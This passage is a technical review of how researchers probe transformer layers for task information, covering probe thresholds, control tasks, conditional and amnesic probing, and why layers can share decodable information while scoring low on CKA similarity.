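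Dalvi and colleagues also looked for redundancy among individual neurons. They grouped neurons whose activations correlated strongly and kept one from each group, which let them discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with no loss in average accuracy. When they chose neurons for each task separately, they kept even fewer, with 290 of BERT's 9,984 for part-of-speech tagging and 10 for detecting duplicate questions. A redundant neuron here is one that the classifier can do without, including any neuron irrelevant to the task. This is nearly the opposite of a redundant layer, which suffices for the task by itself.

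### What the 99% rule counts

The rule tests sufficiency, so it does not require two layers to overlap. If layer 12 matched the oracle and no other layer came close, layer 12 would count as redundant even though no other layer could supply the same features. BERT comes close to this case on the paraphrase task, where layer 12 scored 87.3% and layer 11 scored 85.8%. If the rule required 100% of the oracle's 86.0%, only layer 12 would count as redundant.

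The rule can also miss overlap. Suppose a task requires two facts about a sentence, layers 1 and 2 each hold only the first fact, and layer 3 holds only the second. No single layer matches the oracle, so the count is zero, even though layers 1 and 2 duplicate each other exactly. BERT's layers could therefore duplicate each other a lot even though its count for RTE is zero.

The oracle is an imperfect reference because it can score lower than a single-layer probe. On part of speech, it scored 95.2%, while BERT's layer 6 scored 96.3%. The gap is about ten standard errors, so the choice of test words does not explain it. In principle, the oracle could match any single-layer probe by copying that probe's weights and setting all the others to zero. It probably falls short because 9,984 features are hard to fit well with 150,000 training words and ten passes over the data. Reducing the features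 to 792 by clustering, without using labels, raised accuracy on this task from 95.7% to 96.2%.

A weak oracle makes the test too easy. If the best single layer sets the standard instead, the number of BERT layers that pass on CCG supertags falls from nine to five.

### Word-level and sentence-level tasks

The best-known result of this experiment is the contrast between word-level and sentence-level tasks, but it is confounded because Dalvi and colleagues probed the two kinds of task differently. For the word-level tasks, they probed the pretrained model's representation of the word in question. For the sentence-level tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on the task and then probed a single summary token that the model adds to every text.

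Both differences favour the upper layers on sentence-level tasks. Fine-tuning trains the summary token at the last layer to produce the answer, so the layers nearest it should do best. At the embedding layer, the summary token is the same for every text because attention has not yet moved any information into it. A probe there can do no better than chance, which is why it scored 50.9% on sentiment. The words of the sentence may well have carried sentiment at that layer, but the probe used only the summary token.

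A cleaner comparison would use the pretrained model for both kinds of task and average over all the tokens of a sentence. The fine-tuned results are poor evidence about where pretraining puts sentence-level information, but they are still useful to someone who wants to classify sentences with a fine-tuned BERT without running all its layers.

### Thresholds and sampling error

A threshold of 99% leaves a margin of 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the task. This is many times the standard error for the word-level tasks, but for RTE the margin is 0.7 points and the standard error is 2.8.

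The BERT oracle answered 192 of RTE's 277 questions correctly, and the best layer answered 184, about six short of the threshold. Layer 9 of XLNet was three correct answers short of its threshold. Retraining also changes the scores. The paper's tables variously give the BERT oracle's RTE score as 69.3%, 69.7% and 70.0%. The finding of no redundant layers for RTE is therefore much weaker than the finding of 11 redundant layers for part of speech.

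The standard error of the difference between the two scores is a better measure here than that of a single score, because both probes are tested on the same questions. It depends on the number of questions that only one probe gets right. If there were 40 of these, the standard error would be about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ questions, and the observed difference of eight would be only 1.3 standard errors. At that rate of disagreement, the test set would need around 12,000 questions to bring the standard error down to half the margin. With a smaller set, it is better to report a confidence interval for the difference and allow a third verdict, "undecided", for layers whose interval includes the threshold.

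A percentage of the oracle's score also does not account for how well a probe can do without the network's help. BERT's embedding layer, which does not use context, scored 89.6% on part of speech. A layer that just reaches the 94.2% threshold has made only 83% of the possible gain from the embedding layer's score to the oracle's.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The normalised score is

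$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly. On a new kind of data the probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a worse representation. But the ceiling had dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, and $U$ was 0.78 before and 0.82 after. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent. Some held up against a floor computed from the text alone, and the text largely explained others.

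### Probe capacity and control tasks

A probe needs some limit on its capacity, because an unlimited probe could do the network's processing itself. *Conditional probing*, a 2021 paper discussed below, gives the example of an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the original, although a simple reader can use only the original. Most researchers therefore use linear probes.

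Even a linear probe can learn part of the task from its training data instead of reading it from the representation. For example, a part-of-speech probe that recognises the word "the" can memorise that it is a determiner. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this memorisation with a control task. For part of speech, each word in the vocabulary is assigned one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever it appears. Because these tags carry no linguistic information, a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

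"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but memorised far more of the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

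Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second on part of speech, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe predict both the real and the random tags. Under a 99% rule, the two layers would be interchangeable.

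The interpretation of control tasks is disputed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. This would suggest that the probe was unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. A representation that makes word identity easy to read will help any probe learn random tags, so high control accuracy may reflect the layer as much as the probe.

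In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, linear probes identified a word's base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers of English models, but their selectivity was close to zero. A word's spelling nearly determines its base form, so the real task and the control task can both be solved by recognising the word. One would therefore expect near-zero selectivity even if the layers represent base forms well.

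A control has to test for the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

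### What a layer adds to the others

Neither the 99% rule nor selectivity measures whether a layer holds anything that the other layers lack. Conditional probing does. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline representation $B$ and another on $B$ joined to the representation $R$ under study. The difference,

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]),$$

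is the contribution of $R$ beyond what the probe could already get from $B$. The zeros fill the space where $R$ would go. Simply subtracting the score of $B$ from the score of $R$ gives a different answer, because it penalises $R$ for lacking things that $B$ already supplies. A layer that held the part of speech of ambiguous words only would score worse than plain word embeddings, since most words are unambiguous, yet it would add exactly what the embeddings lack.

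Hewitt and colleagues used the embedding layer as the baseline for conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that faded was what the embeddings already held, while information from context lasted much deeper into the network. In ELMo, conditioning reduced the second layer's deficit on part of speech from 0.04 bits to 0.02. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend.

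The choice of baseline $B$ determines which kind of redundancy the score measures. The score shows what becomes newly decodable at a layer if $B$ contains all the earlier layers, and what is decodable only with that layer's help if $B$ contains all the other layers. In the invented example of three layers and two facts, using all the other layers as $B$ would correctly show that layers 1 and 2 each add nothing to the rest and that layer 3 adds the second fact. But layers 1 and 2 can't necessarily both be discarded, since each scores zero only because the other is present. Finding out which layers can be discarded requires removing layers from the baseline one at a time and testing again after each removal.

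Estimating these differences takes care. In the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, adding BERT's other 12 layers to layer 6 lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 1.1 points, even though the true change cannot be negative. A small gain or loss from a conditional probe on many joined layers is meaningful only if the probe uses a well-chosen penalty on its weights or a reduced set of features. The gain also depends on how much room there was for improvement. In Garg's experiment, the conditional gain for the same target fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the new data, but the room for improvement had also halved.

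### Layer-wise probing of current models

BERT and XLNet are small and old, but work from 2025 and 2026 supports the finding that basic grammatical information is spread through the network. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which covers 25 models up to Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes identified English inflection (such as plural or past tense) with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports a statistically significant effect of clause structure in a median of 94% of layers across 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with a low of 63% in the smallest Gemma. This shows that those layers contain some information about clause structure, but it doesn't show that they contain enough to match an oracle.

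Word identity is easiest to decode in the earliest layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its decodability partly recovered later in the network before declining again near the end.

Language models without fine-tuning carry information about sentence-level tasks well below their top layers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task some intermediate layer, often one near the middle, beat the last layer, and the average improvement was between 2% and 16%. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training objective. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, found that sentiment could be decoded with 86% to 89% accuracy at layer 0 of two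 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy then rose above 97% and stayed there through the upper layers. At the bottom of the fine-tuned BERT, accuracy was only 50.9%, which suggests that much of the earlier contrast came from the set-up.

Long plateaus also occur in larger models. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters predicted which prompts would derail its response. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. A probe on a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses reached 0.72 from the same prompts. This baseline shows how much of the score comes from the wording of the prompts.

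The best layer to probe depends on the task. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) compares probes on the last 16 layers of a model and finds that the best one is about 13 layers from the end on one set of science questions and about 15 on a harder set. Where the probe reads within a layer also matters. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 probes on image and language models at eight points within each layer. Choosing both the best layer and the best point within it gave substantially larger gains over the final layer's output than choosing the layer alone.

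For language models, always probing the same normalisation step at 60% depth recovered 86% of the gain from probing the best location. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best location by test accuracy and describe it as an upper bound. Because they had so many locations to choose from, some of the best location's advantage will be luck. Some locations inside a layer also have more neurons than the residual stream, which gives a linear probe more inputs.

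Probes on all layers joined together are still in use, even when features far outnumber training examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used one to predict whether a model would fail a task without an external tool such as a calculator. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had more than 650,000 features and 900 training examples. With a penalty on its weights, it reached 87.2% accuracy on 2,250 test tasks. An oracle fitted this way is a practical reference, but it would be risky to treat it as the most that a linear probe could extract.

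### Decodable information that the network does not use

A probe has its own weights, so it can read task information along a direction that later layers don't use. The network may have used the information earlier, and the residual stream then carried it forward, or the information may be a by-product of something else the network represents.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses information about a property, such as part of speech, by erasing that information from the last layer's representation. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated both steps on what was left until no classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered representation to BERT's word-prediction step and measured how often it still produced the right word.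 As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

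Word prediction was about 94% accurate before any erasure. Erasing part-of-speech information seriously damaged word prediction, far more than erasing random directions did. Erasing phrase-boundary information caused no damage, although a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample.

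The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, so some information about phrase boundaries may have survived in another form. It also works poorly for properties that take up most of the representation space. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive. The result for phrase boundaries also depends partly on the set-up. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

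They also erased part of speech at each layer in turn. With the words visible, probes could decode part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing it hurt word prediction most at layer 11, by 41 points. When they erased it at any of the first seven layers, the later layers largely rebuilt it. These results partly conflict with *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), a widely cited study that used probes to place part-of-speech tagging at the start of a sequence of processing steps. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, and they also measured different things. The 2019 study measured where a property is easy to extract, while the erasure study measured where the model's output depends on it.

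Choosing layers by probe accuracy can miss those where information affects a model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count shapes, then copied activations from one image's run into another's. Probes could read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy halfway through the network, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers. The tokens covering the shapes held the count only weakly in the middle layers, yet copying one there could change the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens accurately, but copying them had no effect.

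The gap remains in newer language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 Google model, to detect whether statements are true. They split the activations into many features and compared the features that the probe weighted most heavily with those that affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

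## Why layers can share task information without being similar

A probe can work equally well on layers 3 and 11 of a transformer even if layers 4 to 11 contribute nothing to the information it decodes. The residual stream carries that information forward while those layers add unrelated information, which lowers the similarity between layers 3 and 11 without changing the probe's accuracy.

### How information persists in the residual stream

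*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the residual stream as the embeddings plus everything the network has written so far. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the clearest example, an arrangement common in theoretical constructions in which each layer writes only to components that are still zero and every later layer can read what it wrote.

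A small calculation shows how probe accuracy and CKA can differ. Suppose the representation after layer 3 is a single pattern that answers a yes-or-no question, and each later layer adds one new pattern, as large as the first and uncorrelated with all the others. A probe for the answer has perfect accuracy at layer 3 and every later layer. The CKA between a layer with $m$ patterns and a later layer with $n$ patterns is $\sqrt{m/n}$, so layers 3 and 4 score 0.71, layers 10 and 11 score 0.94, and layers 3 and 11 score 0.33. Someone who saw only the constant probe accuracy might conclude that all nine layers do the same work, although layers 4 to 11 only add patterns unrelated to the answer.

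In real networks, layers can delete what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons that write almost the opposite of what they read. They suggested that space in the stream is scarce, since a single feed-forward step typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* later documented such deletion in a four-layer transformer. Deleting task information in this way would end a plateau in probe accuracy.

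Layers can also move information without deleting it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how well an artificial write to the stream keeps its direction in a twelve-layer language model. A write before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the output, while a write in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. Such a change of direction need not destroy information. Oskin also found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of its input. If a layer's whole update were $Mx$, the stream would go from $x$ to $(I+M)x$. As long as $I+M$ is invertible, a linear probe retrained at the new layer could do exactly as well as before. A probe that kept its old weights might fail, and CKA would fall if the map stretched some directions more than others.

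A plateau can also come from recomputation rather than passive storage. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's early layers, later layers largely rebuilt it, so some of them can evidently recompute it. Probe accuracy looks the same in both cases, and conditional probing doesn't distinguish them either, because a layer that recomputes what is already in the stream adds nothing new for the probe.

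Some of the information a probe decodes may not come from training. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer on an arithmetic problem whose closed-form solution involves the quotient $N/B^D$. A probe predicted this quotient best at layer 2, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, but also predicted it well at earlier and later layers. Even with the network's random initial weights, the intermediate quantities were substantially decodable. Training improved the probe's accuracy most at layer 6, four layers after the layer where accuracy peaked.

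### Two dissimilar layers with the same answer

The example with four inputs makes the gap between similarity and decodability exact. As before, let $t=(1,1,-1,-1)$ be the labels for the task and $a=(1,-1,1,-1)$ an unrelated pattern, and add a third pattern, $b=(1,-1,-1,1)$. All three have mean zero and are at right angles to one another. Consider three layers:

$$A=[t,\,3a],\qquad B=[t,\,3b],\qquad C=[3a].$$

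A linear probe decodes $t$ perfectly from $A$ and from $B$. It can even use the same weights for both, since $t$ is the first neuron in each. Yet the two representations have almost nothing else in common:

$$A^\top B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{16}{\sqrt{1312}\,\sqrt{1312}}=\frac{1}{82}\approx 0.012.$$

The score is low because $A$ and $B$ arrange the inputs differently. The nearest neighbour of input 1 is input 3 in $A$ and input 4 in $B$. Both neighbours have the opposite label from input 1, so the dominant arrangement in each representation does not help with the task.

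Layers $A$ and $C$, the pair compared earlier, have a CKA of about 0.994 even though $C$ does not encode $t$. No probe could recover $t$ from $C$, because inputs 1 and 3 have the same activation in $C$ but opposite labels, and so do inputs 2 and 4.

The factor of 3 widens the gap between the scores, but layer $C$ is more similar to $A$ than $B$ is for any factor above about 0.89. If $s$ replaces 3 throughout, the CKA between $A$ and $B$ is $1/(1+s^4)$, and between $A$ and $C$ it is $s^2/\sqrt{1+s^4}$. At $s=1$, where all the patterns are equally large, the scores are 0.50 and 0.71.

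### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

Despite this failure, linear CKA has an exact connection to decoding. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that it measures how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over a particular set of tasks.

Take $M$ inputs and a target $z$, which assigns one number to each input. A linear readout from the layer $X$ is $Xw$, where $w$ holds the weights. Harvey and colleagues choose $w$ to maximise

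$$\frac{1}{M}z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top G(X)\,w.$$

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix $G(X)$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w^*=\frac1M G(X)^{-1}X^\top z$, so the readout is

$$Xw^*=K_Xz,\qquad K_X=\frac1M XG(X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

A second layer $Y$ has the readout $K_Yz$ by the same argument. Because $K_X$ is symmetric, the dot product of the two readouts is

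$$\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=z^\top K_XK_Yz.$$

This is the alignment of the two layers for one task. To average it over many tasks, draw $z$ at random so that its entries have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other, which means $\mathbb E[zz^\top]=I$. Since $z^\top K_XK_Yz$ equals $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Yzz^\top)$, the average is

$$\mathbb E\big[z^\top K_XK_Yz\big]=\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y).$$

Now let the penalty depend only on the size of the weights, with $G(X)=cI$ for some constant $c$. Then $K_X$ is proportional to $XX^\top$, the table of dot products between inputs. The same average can be computed for each layer paired with itself. Dividing by the square root of the product of these two averages cancels the constants and leaves

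$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y).$$

In the four-input example one can list the whole average. With $c=1$ and each target scaled to length one, the alignments are as follows.

| Target | $A$ and $B$ | $A$ and $C$ | $A$ and $A$ | $B$ and $B$ | $C$ and $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 | 81 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
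| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 81 |

A fourth target, with the same value for every input, would complete the set, but it contributes zero because the columns are centred. The totals reproduce both scores, which are $1/\sqrt{82\times82}=1/82$ for $A$ and $B$, and $81/\sqrt{82\times81}\approx0.994$ for $A$ and $C$. The first row is the task, on which $A$ and $B$ agree perfectly and $C$ has no readout.

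The entries of 81 appear because the penalty limits the weights but not the size of the readout, so the optimal weights are largest on neurons that already vary a lot. A pattern three times as large gets three times the weight, which makes its readout nine times as large, and the alignment multiplies two such readouts to give 81. An ordinary regression probe instead scales its output to match the target, however small the neuron's activations are.

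If the penalty instead uses the covariance matrix of the neurons as $G(X)$, the same calculation gives the CCA score based on squared correlations. Large patterns no longer get extra weight, so every 81 in the table becomes a 1. The score for $A$ and $B$ rises to 0.50, but the score for $A$ and $C$ is still higher, at 0.71. Weighting by variance is therefore only part of the problem, because the average also gives tasks $a$ and $b$ the same weight as $t$.

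### Which tasks the average includes

The condition $\mathbb E[zz^\top]=I$ describes an unusual set of tasks. For example, it holds when a fair coin flip decides the label of each input, so two nearly identical sentences get opposite labels half the time. Such a labelling counts as much as any other of the same length. For 10,000 words, "is this word a noun?" is one of $2^{10{,}000}$ possible yes-or-no labellings. Whether two layers agree on it has little effect on the average unless the labelling accounts for much of the variance.

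One can instead choose which tasks to average over. For a general set of targets $z$, Harvey and colleagues show that the average alignment is $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$, where $K_z=\mathbb E[zz^\top]$. If $t$ is the only task of interest, then $K_z=tt^\top$, and the normalised score for $A$ and $B$ is 1. A less drastic choice, which they sketch but leave to later work to investigate fully, is to draw targets that vary smoothly, so that similar inputs tend to get similar values. They also show that the best and worst alignments over all targets of length one are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$. For $A$ and $B$, the largest is 1, reached at $t$, and the smallest is 0.

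A stricter geometric measure doesn't solve the problem. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably scaled representations implies a small average difference between their readouts, but this result covers only the average. The reverse need not hold when the difference between the representations is spread over many dimensions. In the example, Procrustes similarity is 0.95 for $A$ and $C$ and 0.10 for $A$ and $B$, so it ranks the pairs in the same unhelpful order as CKA.

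Something like layer $C$ also appears in real recordings. Bertram and colleagues took small samples of neurons from the mouse retina and visual cortex and compared each sample with the full population. Some samples covered all the response types, and others came from a few groups of neurons that respond alike. CKA and other correlation-based scores were close to their maximum for nearly all the samples, but the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier could drop sharply for the grouped ones. In one set of recordings, accuracy was 0.80 with the broad sample and 0.20 with the grouped one.

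### When similarity does guarantee shared information

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. Layer $C$ is nearly identical to $A$ by CKA but useless for the task. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a high score on a continuous scale such as CKA doesn't meet their definition of similarity. They call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task $Y$ only when neither adds any information about $Y$ to what the other supplies, so that the conditional mutual informations $I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2)$ and $I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ are both zero. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input $X$ in place of $Y$. As they note, both definitions describe exact equivalence.

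The proof uses a hierarchy of tasks. If two representations hold the same information about which of 100 kinds of object is in a picture, they also hold the same information about any grouping of those kinds, such as flowers or vehicles. In general, similarity on $Y$ implies similarity on any coarser task $Y'=g(Y)$. Reconstructing the input is the finest task, and every task that the input determines is a coarser version of it. Two representations that are equivalent for reconstruction are therefore equivalent for all of these tasks.

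$A$ and $C$ fail the first step. Knowing $C$ narrows the input only to $\{1, 3\}$ or $\{2, 4\}$, and $A$ adds one more bit, the value of $t$.

$A$ and $B$ are equivalent in this exact sense, despite their CKA of 0.012. Each layer gives each of the four inputs a different activation vector, so either layer determines the input completely. A simple map turns $A$ into $B$ by multiplying the second neuron $a$ by the first neuron $t$, entry by entry, to get $b$. No linear map can do this, and under linear maps the two layers share only $t$.

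The answer therefore depends on which maps are allowed. Almudévar and Ortega calculate the share of each representation's variance that the best allowed map can predict from the other, and use the lower of the two shares as a score. They prove that allowing more maps never lowers this score. With linear maps, the score is 0.1 for $A$ and $B$ and 0.9 for $A$ and $C$. If products of neurons are also allowed, the score for $A$ and $B$ rises to 1, while the score for $A$ and $C$ stays at 0.9 no matter how many more maps are allowed.

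The tenth missing from $C$ is the part the task needs. A layer could also lose a yes-or-no feature that the task needs and still score 0.999, if that feature makes up 0.1% of the variance.

Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As the similarity score approached 1, one layer could almost certainly replace the other, through a trained map, and keep at least 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low scores also passed this test, which fits the claim that layers can share task information without being similar. High scores may have predicted successful replacement partly because of the choice of task. The networks were tested on the kind of classification they had learned, and class information probably accounts for much of the variance in their later layers. Grammatical number may account for far less of the variance in a language model, and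 the experiments did not include transformers.

When the predictors are limited to a restricted family, the hierarchy is also guaranteed to hold only if the family includes every predictor for the fine task followed by the merging of classes. Linear probes retrained on the coarse labels don't satisfy this condition, as $A$ and $B$ illustrate. A linear classifier can identify all four inputs from either layer, because they lie at the corners of a rectangle. The coarser task is to tell whether the input belongs to the pair 1 and 4 or the pair 2 and 3. One neuron of $B$ is enough to do this, but in $A$ each pair occupies opposite corners, so no straight line separates the pairs. Almudévar and Ortega did retrain a linear classifier for the coarse task in their test on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. Similarity on the 20 groups was still at least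 as high as on the 100 classes, with rare exceptions among very similar pairs, which they attributed to training noise.

Conditional probing directly tests the restricted condition for two layers and a named task. Hewitt and colleagues show that its score estimates conditional usable information when performance is measured by the log-likelihood of the labels. Each layer can serve in turn as the baseline to which the other is added. If both gains in performance are near zero, the layers hold the same information for that task and kind of probe, whatever their CKA.

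### One function, many representations

So far the dissimilar layers have been invented. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how much freedom a trained network really has, using a network simple enough to solve completely. It has two layers and no nonlinearity, so its output is $W_2W_1x$ and its hidden representation is $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

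$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1.$$

The hidden representation changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$, but the output stays the same. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as $W_2$ gives them zero weight or cancels them out. Braun and colleagues derived all the weight settings that minimize training error. Across these settings the hidden representation is almost arbitrary, and they found one in which the hidden activations of the training items form the outline of an elephant. Conversely, changing $W_2$ while keeping $W_1$ fixed gives networks with identical hidden representations but different functions.

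Some solutions leave much less freedom. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific when the training data fix its table of dot products, so the table is the same for every permitted choice of weights. This differs from task-specific redundancy. They then looked for pressures that push a network towards such a representation.

Accuracy on new data does not determine the hidden representation, because it depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Noise in the inputs does not determine it either. Such noise favours networks whose overall map is small, but networks can compute that map through many different hidden representations.

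Noise in the weights does make a difference. An error in $W_2$ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in $W_1$ does more damage when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise and $P$ training examples, the expected loss over the optimal solutions is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $c$ doesn't depend on which solution the network uses. Only solutions with small activations and small readout weights minimise this sum. They all have the same table of dot products, so the CKA between any two of them is 1.

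If the network only has to output $t$, the neuron $3a$ in $A$ contributes nothing, even though it accounts for 36 of the layer's 40 units of squared activation. Robustness to weight noise would remove $3a$ from $A$ and, for the same reason, $3b$ from $B$. Both layers would then represent only $t$, and their CKA would rise from 0.012 to 1.

Braun and colleagues tested whether this also holds for networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered the hidden layers without changing the output by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons whose outputs were unused. When noise was added to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, although the duplicated neurons partly averaged out the noise. They also reshaped one network's activations into a picture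 of two elephants without changing any of its predicted classes on the training set.

Ordinary training may provide some of this pressure, since it often favours small weights. But the theorem concerns the task a network was trained on, which for a language model is predicting the next token in all kinds of text. A layer that holds only what it needs for that task still holds a lot that is irrelevant to part-of-speech tagging or sentiment. The neuron $3a$ looks unnecessary to someone probing for $t$, but a later layer may need it for something else.

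### When hard tasks should produce alignment

*Contravariance Theory* develops the opposite side of the argument, that any two networks that solve the same task should resemble each other more when the task is harder. Two networks may solve an easy task in unrelated ways because it has many solutions, but a harder task rules out more of those solutions. The paper formalizes this idea in theorems about networks with the same sequence of layers that solve the same task.

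The theorems call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one representation into the other without losing information. Two layers are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from order and scale. Suppose two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and the task requires at least $m$ of the $d$ neurons in the earlier layer. Then, under some technical conditions, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the neurons in that layer have an exact counterpart in the other network. For example, if a task requires 600 of a layer's 768 neurons, at least 78% of the layer's neurons have a counterpart.

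The argument relies on the kink in a ReLU neuron's response where its input crosses zero. An affine map that loses no information can't remove a kink, so the next layers can agree only if the two networks have their kinks in the same places. A neuron that the task doesn't need leaves no kink in the next layer, so the theorem doesn't constrain it. If the task needs only $t$, the unrelated content of $A$ and $B$ can therefore differ.

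A second theorem explains why networks should be weakly aligned. If two networks agree up to an affine map at the last layer, they also agree at the layer before it, and so on back through the earlier layers. This requires each layer to be minimal, meaning that no neuron is superfluous given the others, and it can fail for a vanishingly small share of possible weight settings.

Even then, CKA may stay low. The matching theorem specifies which kinds of neuron both networks contain but not how many copies of each. Nine copies of a neuron $a$ change the table of dot products exactly as much as one neuron $3a$. A regression from one layer to the other can adjust its weights to account for the copies, but CKA can't. *Contravariance Theory* proposes removing such duplicates before comparing dot products, and proves that what remains follows the alignment theorems.

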